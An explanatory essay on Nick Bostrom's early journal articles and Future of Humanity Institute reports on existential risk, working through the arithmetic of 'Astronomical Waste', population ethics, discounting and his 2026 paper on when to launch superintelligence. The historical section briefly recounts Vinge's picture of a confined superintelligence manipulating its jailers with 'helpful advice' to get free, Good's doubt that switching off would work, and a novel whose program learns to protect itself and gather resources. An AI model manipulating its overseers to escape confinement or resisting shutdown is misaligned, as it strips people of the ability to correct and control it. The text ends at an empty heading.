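# The journal articles that formalized early arguments about superintelligence risk, and the technical reports beside them

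## The ideas before the articles, and the institute behind them

Between 2003 and 2013, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published three journal articles about humanity's long-term future and how machines might shape it. "Astronomical Waste" (*Utilitas*, 2003) is about the value lost while the resources of space go unused. "The Superintelligent Will" (*Minds and Machines*, 2012) is about the goals of a superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" (*Global Policy*, 2013) is about risks that could cause Earth-originating intelligent life to go extinct prematurely, or permanently and drastically destroy its potential. The Future of Humanity Institute, a research group that Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005, also issued technical reports on related subjects. The best known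 is a 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation, a computer model of a particular brain detailed enough to reproduce its function.

### The worry before 2003

The worry about superintelligent machines was decades old by then, but it had appeared mostly outside philosophy journals. Its best-known early version came from I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is such an activity, the machine could design better ones, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was "docile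 enough" to explain how to control it. Good discussed the danger only in that last clause. He opened the paper by declaring that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and spent most of it on a theory of how brains store meaning.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, made that clause his subject. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years (he would be surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030) and named human extinction as one possible result. He did not expect confinement to work. He compared it to being locked in a house by jailers who think a million times more slowly than the prisoner, who within a few years of his own time would surely think of "helpful advice" that happened to set him free. He also distrusted built-in rules, because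 rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable, and competition would favor machines with looser rules. The jail analogy assumes that the prisoner wants to get out, and Vinge left mostly open why a machine would want that, or anything else in particular.

Much of the discussion that followed took place by email. The Extropy Institute, a Californian organization of transhumanists (people who favor using technology to overcome human biological limits), ran a mailing list that Bostrom joined in the 1990s. In *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005), he judged the quality of such lists very mixed but thought the best exchanges were well ahead of anything in printed books or journals. It is now hard to check who said what first because subscribers had agreed to keep the posts from before 1998 private, as Luke Muehlhauser explains in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. Muehlhauser's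 timeline of earlier ideas runs from Samuel Butler's 1863 essay on machines displacing humans to Vinge's 1993 essay. It also includes a 1970 paper in which Good doubted that switching off the power would work, and a 1977 novel whose program learns to protect itself and gather resources. Bostrom was therefore not the first to have these ideas, and his articles are of interest for what he did with them.

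In 1998 Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, partly to make transhumanism respectable and free it from what critics saw as cultishness. The association's online journal, later renamed the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, published Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks.

### Bostrom's institute at Oxford

Bostrom studied philosophy, mathematics, logic and artificial intelligence at Gothenburg, then took postgraduate degrees in philosophy, physics and computational neuroscience, according to the journalist Tom Ough in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. At Oxford he met James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who gave the university over £70 million in 2005, then the largest gift in its history. A small part of it funded the Future of Humanity Institute, at first for three years.

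Bostrom published "Astronomical Waste" two years before the Future of Humanity Institute existed, and the institute marks it "pre-FHI" in its list of key papers.

The neuroscientist Anders Sandberg, one of the first researchers Bostrom hired, wrote the institute's closing history, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024). He warns that his account is neither complete nor unbiased, but it gives funding figures. The Martin School, the Oxford body that distributed Martin's money, granted £1.3 million for 2006 to 2012 and £1.2 million for 2012 to 2014. Large grants came only after Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) became a bestseller. The foundation Open Philanthropy gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The 2008 roadmap and the articles of 2012 and 2013 all predate these larger grants.

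The early institute had three salaried researchers besides the director, and Sandberg recalls that they felt strong pressure to write papers other academics would recognize as academic work. Between November 2005 and July 2007 they produced 40 journal papers, some of them on less relevant topics that brought in money. The first major project, which had European Union funding, dealt with the ethics of human enhancement, and artificial intelligence was not yet the center of the work. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk, and its chapter on AI grew until it became *Superintelligence*. "The Superintelligent Will" came out while he was writing the book.

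The Faculty of Philosophy housed the institute throughout, but the two never agreed on what work counted. Niel Bowerman, the institute's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the Faculty valued "peer-reviewed papers in prestigious journals that get cited a lot", while the institute valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". In 2020 the Faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising. In late 2023 it decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. Sandberg says bureaucracy slowly suffocated the institute. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had helped to run it, wrote that being uncooperative had constantly done it serious harm. The university gave Ough only a general statement, so the public record of the dispute comes largely from former staff.

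### Articles, reports and what a referee checks

Four kinds of publication come up in this history, and they differ in who decides that a text should appear.

- **Refereed article.** A journal's editors send a submitted paper to experts, who assess it, and the editors then accept it, ask for changes or turn it down.
- **Invited conference paper.** The organizers of a meeting ask someone to speak and may print the talk afterwards. The invitation does most of the selecting. Practice on review varies, and Abertay University advises its students that formally published conference papers may be peer reviewed, while unpublished ones may not count as academic publishing at all.
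- **Working paper.** An author circulates a preliminary version, often to collect comments. The University of Queensland Library notes that it may later become an article, a book chapter or a technical paper.
- **Technical report.** An institution issues a paper in its own numbered series, without a journal's refereeing. In the ordinary case it gives a sponsor the results of a project. The Future of Humanity Institute used the form more freely: the brain emulation roadmap is #2008-3, and Sandberg's history of the institute is #2024-1.

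Labels such as "journal article" and "technical report" describe how a work was published, not how good it is. For example, Good's 1965 paper first appeared in the book series *Advances in Computers*, and forty years later Virginia Tech, where he had taught, reissued it as Technical Report 05-3.

Refereeing in philosophy also differs from refereeing in laboratory science because there is usually no experiment to examine. In its *Instructions to Referees*, the Australasian Journal of Philosophy asks two main questions: does the paper achieve what it sets out to do, and is a paper with those aims worth publishing? To answer, a referee considers whether the argument is valid or cogent, whether the method suits the question, and whether the paper is new and significant. A referee who thinks the conclusion is false should still recommend a paper that meets the standards of the discipline, and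 should not reject it merely because they have thought of an ingenious objection. But it does count against publication if the author has missed a straightforward objection that most informed philosophers would raise.

Other journals divide the task differently. Referees for the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* advise the editors, who make the decision, by commenting on a paper's interest, originality, importance, competence and scholarliness (BJPS, *Information for Referees*). Practice can also fall short of the instructions. In Daily Nous' *The Questions a Referee Should Ask of the Paper They’re Reviewing* (2023), a philosopher complains that referees give too much weight to their own, often idiosyncratic, verdict on whether an argument succeeds. He would rather they asked whether other experts would agree, and whether the paper would move a reasonable, well-informed agnostic.

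These guidelines are recent and come from journals other than those that published Bostrom's three articles, so they show the general custom, not how his manuscripts were handled. Under that custom, a referee who passes a paper has judged the argument competent and worth answering. Neither journal tells its referees to recalculate figures borrowed from astronomy or neuroscience, and a philosopher may not be able to, so acceptance doesn't establish that anyone checked them.

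### What "formalized" means here

The three articles formalize arguments by defining terms, naming the main claims and setting out the premises so that a reader can accept or reject them one at a time. This is a weaker sense of "formalize" than the mathematical one, since none of the articles has axioms or proves a theorem, and words such as "intelligence" and "value" keep some of their everyday vagueness.

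Good's passage shows what there is to gain, because he came close to doing it himself. Set out in steps, his argument runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. So there would be an intelligence explosion.

Step 3 follows from the first two, but step 4 follows from step 3 only with a further premise, which Good did not write down, that each generation of machines improves on the last by enough, and fast enough, for the process to run away. Good's flowing prose, with its "unquestionably", makes the missing premise easy to overlook. Someone who expects every improvement to be harder than the one before can accept the first three steps and reject the fourth. Vinge made a related point that if people cannot automate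 the complicated work of designing hardware, progress levels off and no runaway begins.

### Five terms the arguments rely on

**Expected value** is a way of comparing options whose results are uncertain. Multiply the value of each possible result by its probability, then add up the products. Take a choice between two rescue plans, where the second most likely saves nobody:

- Plan A saves 100 people for certain: 1 × 100 = 100 lives.
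- Plan B has a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving 1,000,000 people: 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 lives.

Plan B fails 999 times in 1,000 but has ten times the expected value, so anyone who ranks options by expected value has to choose it. Many people are uncomfortable with that, and more so as the chance of success shrinks and the prize grows. Bostrom's arguments about the far future involve very large prizes.

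An agent pursues a **final goal** for its own sake and an **instrumental goal** because it helps achieve a final goal. A woman who learns Portuguese to get a job in Lisbon has an instrumental goal, while a classmate who learns it for love of the language has a final one. The two may do the same homework, so an observer cannot infer their final goals from their behavior. The difference shows when circumstances change, such as when the job disappears and only the classmate still has a reason to study.

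The other two terms come from population ethics, the part of moral philosophy that deals with choices affecting how many people will ever live. On the **total view**, an outcome is better the more total well-being it contains, so adding good lives is a gain. On a **person-affecting view**, only the well-being of people who exist or will exist anyway matters, so adding people is not in itself a gain. Suppose one future holds a billion people, each with a well-being of 10 on some scale, and another holds the same people at the same level plus a second billion, also at 10. The larger future is twice as good on the total view but no better on the person-affecting view, because nobody in the original billion is better off.

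Person-affecting views give full weight to some people not yet born, such as a child who will be born next year whatever we do. They differ from the total view on extinction. Both count the deaths and suffering of the people whom a catastrophe strikes, but only the total view also counts the good lives that would have followed. If those lives could number in the trillions, their loss far outweighs the other harms on the total view.

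### The articles and main reports by date

- **2003, article:** "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom on what delay in settling space costs, and why safety should still come before speed.
- **2008, report:** *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, Sandberg and Bostrom's poll of conference participants on the chances of disaster and extinction by 2100.
- **2008, report:** *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap*, Sandberg and Bostrom on the scanning, modeling and computing power that emulating a human brain would take.
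- **2010, report:** *Utility Indifference*, Stuart Armstrong's proposal for making a machine indifferent to whether a chosen event happens.
- **2011, report:** *Machine Intelligence Survey*, Sandberg and Bostrom's poll of participants at an Oxford conference on when human-level machines might arrive.
- **2012, article:** "The Superintelligent Will", Bostrom on how intelligence relates to final goals, and on the instrumental goals that many agents would share.
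- **2013, article:** "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority", Bostrom's classification of existential risks and his case for making their reduction a leading aim.
- **2013, report:** *Racing to the Precipice*, a mathematical model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman of teams that skimp on safety to finish first.

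## The cost of delay and the greater cost of failure: "Astronomical Waste" (2003)

In "Astronomical Waste", a seven-page paper in the journal *Utilitas*, Bostrom estimates how many lives humanity fails to create for every second it delays settling space. The number is so large that speeding up technology looks like the best thing a utilitarian could do. Halfway through, he argues that the same reasoning favors safety, because a civilization that destroys itself loses its whole future rather than only the period of delay. He ends by asking what follows for people who reject the total view, and his answer there is less clear-cut.

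### Counting the lives

Bostrom (2003) opens by describing stars whose energy goes unused. An advanced civilization could have used that energy to support people with worthwhile lives. He mentions an earlier estimate that at least 10⁴⁶ potential lives are lost for each century that humanity delays settling its own supercluster, the large collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. He sets this estimate aside because it assumes that a civilization could use all of the wasted resources, which no known technology comes close to doing.

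His own estimate needs three round numbers, some of them from unrefereed sources:

- The Virgo Supercluster contains about 10¹³ stars.
- With advanced nanotechnology, a civilization could build a computer around each star that performs 10⁴² operations per second.
- A human brain performs about 10¹⁷ operations per second, or fewer.

The people in this calculation are simulated minds whose experiences are like ours, and Bostrom thinks that simulating their surroundings would not take much more computing power. The arithmetic is short:

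1. All the stars together would supply 10¹³ × 10⁴² = 10⁵⁵ operations per second.
2. That is enough to run 10⁵⁵ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸ minds at once.
3. If a life lasts a century, a century of delay costs 10³⁸ lives.
4. A century has about 3.2 × 10⁹ seconds, so each second costs about 3 × 10²⁸ lives.

Bostrom rounds the last figure up to 10²⁹. A few paragraphs later he writes "more than" 10²⁹, which overstates his own result about threefold. This error does not matter, because any of the three inputs could be wrong by much more than that.

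For readers who doubt that a simulation could be a person, Bostrom gives a second version with ordinary biological humans, ten billion around an average star. The supercluster would then hold 10¹³ × 10¹⁰ = 10²³ people at a time, and each second of delay would cost about 3 × 10¹³ lives, which this time he rounds down to "over ten trillion". The two versions differ by a factor of 10¹⁵, but Bostrom says the exact numbers matter less than the fact that they are huge.

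In both versions, the lives are "lost" only in the sense that they never begin, and whether that counts as a loss is a question of population ethics. Someone who thinks it does seems to have a very strong reason to hurry, because settling space one second sooner would add at least ten trillion lives, a benefit few charities could match.

### From speed to safety

Bostrom thinks this is the wrong lesson. A utilitarian who wants as many worthwhile lives as possible has to consider the chance that settlement never happens, as well as when it starts. He makes the argument in prose, but a small formula shows what it depends on.

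Let T be how long the resources of space would remain usable, d the delay before anyone uses them, and p the probability that humanity ever uses them. If value builds up at a steady rate once settlement begins, and failure yields nothing, then expected value is proportional to p(T − d).

Now suppose that some precaution raises the probability of success by Δp and costs d years.

1. Without the precaution, expected value is proportional to pT.
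2. With it, expected value is proportional to (p + Δp)(T − d).
3. The second is larger when d is less than T × Δp ÷ (p + Δp).

Since p + Δp cannot be more than 1, the longest acceptable delay is always at least T × Δp. Bostrom says only that galaxies last for billions of years. If T is just one billion years and Δp is one percentage point, the longest acceptable delay is at least 0.01 × 1,000,000,000 = 10 million years. This matches his statement that reducing existential risk by a single percentage point justifies a delay of over 10 million years. If the chance of success starts at 50 percent instead of near 100, the same reduction justifies a delay of almost 20 million years.

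A one-year delay is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by about one in a billion, or a ten-millionth of a percentage point. Someone who proposed spending a year on extra safety checks would only have to show that the checks helped by that much.

The same trade-off can be measured in lives. With simulated minds, a year of delay loses 10³⁶ lives, and a billion years of settlement would contain 10⁴⁵. Raising the chance of that future by one percentage point is therefore worth 10⁴³ expected lives, or 10 million times the loss from a year's delay. With biological humans the figures are 10²¹, 10³⁰ and 10²⁸, and the ratio is again 10 million. The number of stars and the speed of the brain cancel out of this ratio. They matter for comparing space settlement with, say, treating malaria, but the choice between speed and safety depends only on the time available and the odds of success. A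 reader can therefore accept the second half of the article while distrusting the astronomy in the first.

People alive now could cause or prevent delays of years or decades, not millions of years. Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk should be a standard utilitarian's "priority number one, two, three and four", and shortens the utilitarian rule to "Minimize existential risk!" He overstates this slightly when he writes that even the smallest effect on the probability of settlement outweighs any effect on its timing. With T at a billion years, a precaution that improves the odds by one in a trillion justifies a delay of only about nine hours. The dispute over whether chances that small should guide anyone's choices grew after the 2013 article.

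### What a year costs as the universe expands

A slow civilization loses galaxies as well as time, because the accelerating expansion of space carries distant galaxies permanently out of reach. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the Future of Humanity Institute, calculated how fast this happens in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021). The paper defines the "affectable universe" as everything that a signal leaving Earth today at the speed of light could ever reach. This is a sphere with a radius of 16.5 billion light years, containing about 20 billion galaxies.

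Every year of delay puts about three whole galaxies beyond reach. In proportion, that is one part in five billion. Ord's table shows how slowly the losses mount:

| Delay before setting out | Reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | about 0.02% |
| 10 million years | about 0.2% |
| 100 million years | about 2% |
| 1 billion years | about 20% |
| 10 billion years | about 80% |
| 150 billion years | all but the 55 galaxies of our own group |

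It would take 50 million years to lose 1 percent. By this measure, an extra percentage point in the chance of survival is worth at least 50 million years of delay, so Bostrom's "over 10 million" looks cautious. Bostrom counts starlight going unused in one supercluster, while the other estimate counts galaxies moving out of reach across a far larger region, but by either count a year's delay loses very little of the whole. The percentages barely change if ships travel at 2 percent of the speed of light instead of close to it, though they depend on the standard model of an accelerating universe being right.

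Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, had already warned against letting the vanishing galaxies push humanity into "a grand strategy of haste", since the relative loss is what matters. A year's delay is worthwhile if it brings an improvement of one part in five billion in the speed of the ships, the odds of surviving until launch, or the quality of what people build when they arrive.

### Is an extra good life a gain?

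Under the formula, every additional good life adds value. Bostrom tries to make this easier to accept. He says well-being need not mean pleasure and could include close relationships, noble character or self-expression. He also says that not everything of value has to add up across people, as long as a significant part does. These concessions let more people accept the argument, but not those who deny that creating a happy person is a gain.

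The total view also has a well-known problem, which the philosopher Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. Ten billion people with a well-being of 80 each have a total of 800 billion. A trillion people with a well-being of 1 each, whose lives are barely worth living, have a total of 1,000 billion, so the second world is better on the total view. Most people find that hard to believe, and an argument that relies on enormous numbers of possible people is open to the same doubt.

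Rejecting the total view weakens the case for haste more than the case for safety. If what matters at each moment is the average well-being of the people then alive, filling a supercluster with people adds nothing by itself, so delaying it loses nothing unless life in space would be better than life on Earth. Extinction would still cut off every good year to come. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, a chapter on how to compare changes to humanity's future, Ord notes that his method of adding up value over time works for this kind of average view, for the total view and for some person-affecting views, but not if what matters is the average well-being of everyone who will ever live.

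In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), Greaves and MacAskill cite Bostrom's article as a precedent that rests on total utilitarianism. They argue that the far future should dominate important choices under a much wider range of moral and empirical views.

Bostrom also assumes that the future lives would be worth living. He calls this a weak assumption, because people commonly suppose that most lives today are worthwhile, and a civilization able to settle a supercluster could probably give its members at least tolerable conditions. But it might not do so. If it ran vast numbers of miserable minds instead, delaying settlement would be good because it would prevent suffering.

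A less bleak doubt is that the future may be good but far worse than it could be. *Better Futures*, an essay series from the research organization Forethought, starts from the view that humanity has a better than 80 percent chance of surviving this century but would then achieve less than 10 percent of what the best feasible futures offer. If those limits are treated as exact figures, the expected value is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, on a scale where 1 is certain survival followed by the best future. Making survival certain would raise it to 0.10, while making the future as good as possible, with survival still at 80 percent, would raise it to 0.80. The rule "Minimize existential risk!" would then miss most of what is at stake, unless a permanently mediocre future counts as an existential catastrophe. Bostrom's definition could include such a future, since it covers lost potential as well as extinction.

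### Does a later life count for less?

Economists often discount the future, giving a benefit less weight the later it comes. Bostrom says that his conclusion could survive "some degree" of discounting, but it is easy to work out that this degree is very small.

The 2003 argument needs a discount rate close to zero. At 3 percent a year, each year of delay takes about 3 percent off the value of the whole future. Raising the chance of survival from 99 to 100 percent is then worth a delay of about four months, compared with over 10 million years without discounting. It is worth even a 30-year delay only if the rate is below roughly 0.03 percent a year.

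Ord defends a discount rate of exactly zero for value itself. He points out that the usual reasons for discounting money do not apply. A dollar today is worth more than a dollar in fifty years because people can invest it and because their descendants will probably be richer, but neither fact makes a descendant's happiness matter less. People may prefer their own treats sooner, but in experiments they are roughly indifferent about when someone else receives a benefit. He also notes that most moral philosophers reject discounting lives merely because they come later, as did some eminent economists.

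A reader who isn't persuaded will reach a different answer from Bostrom even if they accept all of his astronomy. Separately, the risk that humanity might later die out for unrelated reasons makes distant benefits less certain, and if that risk is constant, it works much like a discount rate. Critics raised this problem against the 2013 article.

### Could anyone really settle the galaxies?

Settlement on this scale would need machines far beyond anything that exists. Ord writes that a ship crossing between groups of galaxies would have to survive for millions of years and still be able to slow down and found a settlement on arrival. The trip would be especially hard for biological humans. A ship slower than about 0.2 percent of the speed of light might never leave the Milky Way. Because volume grows with the cube of distance, a civilization expanding at a tenth of the speed of light could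 reach only a thousandth of the matter available at full light speed.

The argument about waste in the first half of the article depends on space colonization, but the preference for safety does not. Even without colonization, Earth should remain habitable for roughly another billion years. If ten billion people were alive at any time and each lived for a century, that would allow 10¹⁷ lives. This is far fewer than the 10³⁰ in the biological version, but still more than ten million times the number of people alive today. The usable time T would still be about a billion years, so raising the chance of survival by one percentage point would justify a very long delay.

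Bostrom's steady rate may also overstate the loss from delay. Ord expects that a civilization could run most of its computations, and so support most of its lives, long after the galaxy groups have drifted apart. In that case, delay loses only the share of resources that burns away or escapes before anyone can collect it.

### Can speed and safety come apart?

In the formula, p and d are independent, so a planner can change one without changing the other, but real technologies affect both. Research that would bring space settlement closer might also produce a weapon that prevents it.

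*On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord's essay for Forethought, shows that the value of faster progress depends on whether it also brings forward humanity's end. If all progress came a year earlier and humanity still ended on a fixed date, such as when the sun burns out, people would skip a year at today's quality of life and gain one at the final, probably much higher, quality. But if progress leads to an invention that destroys humanity, that invention would also come a year earlier, and people would lose a year without gaining another. Ord compares this to skipping an early track on an album that keeps improving, where the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer good song.

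In his chapter on trajectories, he makes the comparison using v₀ for the value that humanity produces per year now, vₑ for the value per year at the end, and δt for the time by which progress moves forward.

- If the end date is fixed, the gain is about (vₑ − v₀) × δt.
- If the end moves forward too, the result is a loss of about v₀ × δt.
- If instead people multiply the chance of surviving a near-term danger by a factor γ, the gain is (γ − 1) × the average value per year × the length of the future.

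Only the last expression contains the length of the future. Raising the chance of survival from 80 to 81 percent makes γ equal to 81 ÷ 80 = 1.0125, which adds 1.25 percent to the expected value of everything to come. A one-year advance adds one good year, whether the future lasts a thousand years or a trillion. For a species with a million years ahead of it, most of them at a high and steady level of value, a one-year advance is worth about as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of survival. Ord thinks that improvement is much easier to achieve, since moving everything forward by a year might take the work of every living person for a year.

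This agrees with the 2003 article but goes further in one respect. Bostrom assumed a fixed end, the death of the galaxies. If the end depends instead on what people invent, hurrying may bring no benefit that safety would have to outweigh.

Some kinds of progress make people safer, however, and an economist who expects humanity to spend more on protection as it grows richer may want to get through the dangerous period quickly. Leopold Aschenbrenner built a model of this idea in 2020, in which faster growth can improve long-run survival even while it raises risk in the short run. Ord grants that progress might protect humanity from natural disasters, but replies that natural extinction risk is small and that the larger dangers seem to come from progress itself. He would rather people worked out which kinds of progress to speed up. That seems the better question for anyone deciding what to fund,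 because progress includes both vaccines and nuclear weapons, and their average effect isn't much help in choosing between them.

### If only actual people count

Bostrom also asks whether a utilitarian who holds the person-affecting view should favor speed or safety. His answer depends on whether anyone alive today could live to see space settled.

Suppose that nobody alive in 2003 will live long enough to benefit from space colonization. Sudden extinction would then take an average of about 40 years from each of the six billion people alive that year, or 240 billion years of life in total. Bostrom regards this as a very large disaster, but broadly comparable in scale to poverty, hunger and disease. A person-affecting utilitarian should therefore treat existential risk as very important but not as the only priority, and where they should focus their effort would depend on where they could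 do the most good.

He doubts, though, that anyone can be sure of dying before the event. Many technologists thought a breakthrough might stop or reverse aging within decades. He concedes that such forecasts have a poor record, but thinks this also weakens the case for confidently predicting that no breakthrough will come. He thinks it would be unwarranted to put the chance of one below, say, 1 percent.

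That small chance could outweigh everything else if the benefit is large enough. A person who lived to share in the resources of space might enjoy "billions of subjective years" with enlarged mental powers. If each year counts equally, a 1 percent chance of one billion years is worth an expected 10 million years, compared with the 40 that person would otherwise lose to extinction. Bostrom acknowledges the objection that more resources soon stop making people happier, and notes that Bill Gates does not seem dramatically better off than many people of modest means. But he thinks longer life and greater mental capacity might not lose their value in the same way.

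For a person-affecting utilitarian who accepts all this, extinction and dying of old age a year too soon are both catastrophes, because the people alive now have to survive until the technology arrives. This gives them a reason for speed that hardly matters on the total view. Bostrom says that they must balance the risk of dying of old age against the risk of a disaster that kills the species, whereas a total utilitarian should choose safety whenever it conflicts with speed.

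The article has little to do with artificial intelligence. Bostrom mentions computers mainly as places where human minds might run, and he mentions a "singularity" once, as one way people now living might get to enjoy the far future. He does not discuss a machine with goals of its own. He writes about the speed of technological development in general, and readers later applied the argument to AI.

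That application raises a problem the article does not address. Bostrom defines existential risk in terms of Earth-originating intelligent life, which would arguably include machines built on Earth. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, rejects the use of the 2003 argument to oppose faster AI, mainly because of which risks the original argument covered. If machines replaced people and then filled the galaxies with worthwhile lives, a strict total utilitarian could not count the outcome as a near-total loss, though it would be one if the machines felt nothing or wanted nothing worth having.

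### Bostrom returns to the living in 2026

Bostrom (2026) returns to the person-affecting question in a working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He asks when people now alive should want superintelligence to arrive if they care about the length and quality of their own lives. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and waiting for a safer operation has its own risks.

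The simplest version is a choice between launching at once and never launching. Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence works out, medicine could hold everybody's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1 ÷ 0.0007, or around 1,400 years. Let x be the probability that the launch kills everyone. Launching raises life expectancy when

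(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever x is below about 97 percent. Much of this comes from the 1,400 years. If success gave people only 60 years instead of 40, the limit would be 1 − 40 ÷ 60, or 33 percent.

Few people would choose between now and never, so Bostrom lets safety research reduce the danger while the world waits. He treats death before the launch as a constant risk m₀ of 1 in 40 per year, and death after a successful launch as a constant risk m₁ of 1 in 1,400. The chance of catastrophe starts at p₀ and falls at a continuous rate r. The best time to launch is then

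t* = (1 ÷ r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)],

or immediately, if that comes out negative. In words, people should wait as long as another year of research saves more expected life than another year of ordinary deaths takes away. Starting from a 50 percent chance of catastrophe, the formula gives these results:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 50% |
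| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.0% |

The longest waits come at middling rates of progress. Very fast research soon finishes the job, while very slow research brings too little improvement to justify the deaths that occur during the wait. The top row is uncomfortable because everyone accepts even odds of failure when waiting wouldn't improve them.

Bostrom then discounts future years at 3 percent, which lengthens the best wait in the 10 percent row from 9.4 to 11.3 years because the distant centuries count for less. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good as life now, the wait falls to 6.7 years. People who would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once should wait somewhat longer.

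In a more detailed model he separates the time before anyone can build such a system from a deliberate pause afterwards. He expects researchers to learn faster once they can examine the system itself, so that pausing for a few months then improves safety more than the same delay earlier. He sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many of his scenarios the best pause lasts between a few months and a few years. If researchers can also test the system, the best plan is to let the results determine the launch date, launching soon if the tests keep passing and holding back if they keep failing.

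Different people would want different launch dates. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so an ethic that gives extra weight to the worst off favors an even earlier launch. Bostrom also lists ways a pause might backfire, for instance by pushing work into military programs or less careful countries, or by becoming a permanent ban. He states that the analysis alone does not support any particular policy.

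Assuming a constant 1 in 40 risk of death each year makes his answers favor shorter waits. At that rate, about 200 million of the world's roughly eight billion people would die in the first year, but 170,000 deaths a day come to only 62 million. Most people have decades left, and deaths cluster in old age. With today's actual death rate, a bit under 0.8 percent a year, the same formula gives a wait of about 20 years instead of 9.4. That overcorrects, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, but the best wait in this case is probably a good deal longer than the table suggests.

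### Has he changed his mind?

Most of the recommendation was already in the 2003 article, in the passage on person-affecting utilitarians, though it sounds like a reversal of "Minimize existential risk!" The two answers differ because the two views weigh delay so differently. On the total view, a year of waiting has to improve the chance of success by about one in a billion to be worthwhile. For people now alive, under the 2026 assumptions, it has to make up for the death of about one person in forty. In a note, Bostrom still cites the older article as having shown that very long delays can be best from an impersonal standpoint, one that counts possible future people.

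In 2003, however, the person-affecting utilitarian also had obligations to people who will come to exist, while the 2026 models cover only people who already exist. The benefit is also more modest, about 1,400 years of good health rather than a share in the riches of space. The models leave out the impersonal perspective, which gave the first article its main conclusion. In the preface to an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom explains that he had planned to analyze that perspective too, but because of length he left it for future work that "might never get done".

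Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who counts Bostrom among the main influences on his thinking about AI, finds this hard to excuse. His 2026 essay *Full speed ahead!* describes the restriction to existing people as a kind of deniability. Bostrom can defend a reckless-sounding conclusion by saying that he only calculated what one moral view implies, but he chose which view to work out first, at a time when companies are racing to build the technology. Häggström also thinks the model leaves out most of what people want. He cares about future generations, and he suspects that an average person, offered a very long life in exchange for even a 1 percent chance of everyone dying, would think the question mad.

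Readers raised similar objections in the *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* discussion on the forum LessWrong. Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences, and pointed out that he had considered concern for relatives. Wanting one's children to live favors waiting, while wanting one's parents to live favors haste, and he expects the two to roughly cancel. He added that he would not argue that the person-affecting stance is correct, or that he endorses it all things considered. This answers the charge that he has abandoned his earlier view, but his calculation still leaves out living people's preference that humanity continue.

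Averages also hide the difference between a risk everyone shares and certain death for some. Bostrom says in a note that the probability of catastrophe can be read as the expected share of the population that dies. On that reading, the simple model treats a 97 percent chance that everyone dies the same as a launch that is certain to kill 97 percent of people and give the rest 1,400 years of life. Hardly anyone would accept the second as a way to raise life expectancy. The later models reduce the problem by accounting for risk aversion and who benefits, but they still add up gains and losses across people who never agreed to the gamble.

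Häggström's central demand is consent. He admits that requiring it from every person on Earth would amount to a ban, so he asks for a solid majority of the world's population, and he complains that Bostrom never mentions the subject. He also fears what policymakers will do with the paper, and at least one early summary supports this fear. Clark (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, introduced the argument in a February issue of his newsletter, *Import AI 445*, by saying that superintelligence could save and extend lives, "so we should go for it".

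## Existential risk and the rule of maximizing the chance of an acceptable outcome

The slogan "Minimize existential risk!" in the 2003 article relied on a term from a paper of the year before. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, arrived at the term by sorting risks according to how many people they affect and how badly:

| | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| **Personal** | a stolen car | a fatal car crash |
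| **Local** | a recession in one country | genocide |
| **Global** | a thinner ozone layer | existential risk |

Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth, or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He called a harm "terminal" if it kills people or irreversibly prevents them from living the sort of life they hope for, as a lifetime in prison would. A world war with conventional weapons would be "endurable" because humanity could eventually recover.

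Some readers find this ranking callous. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that it sets the bar needlessly high and puts disasters that cause mass suffering in a lesser category. Bostrom had written that calling a disaster "endurable" does not mean it is acceptable or unimportant. That answers the charge of indifference, but ranking disasters by permanence could still draw money and attention away from those that people would have to live through.

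### The 2013 definition

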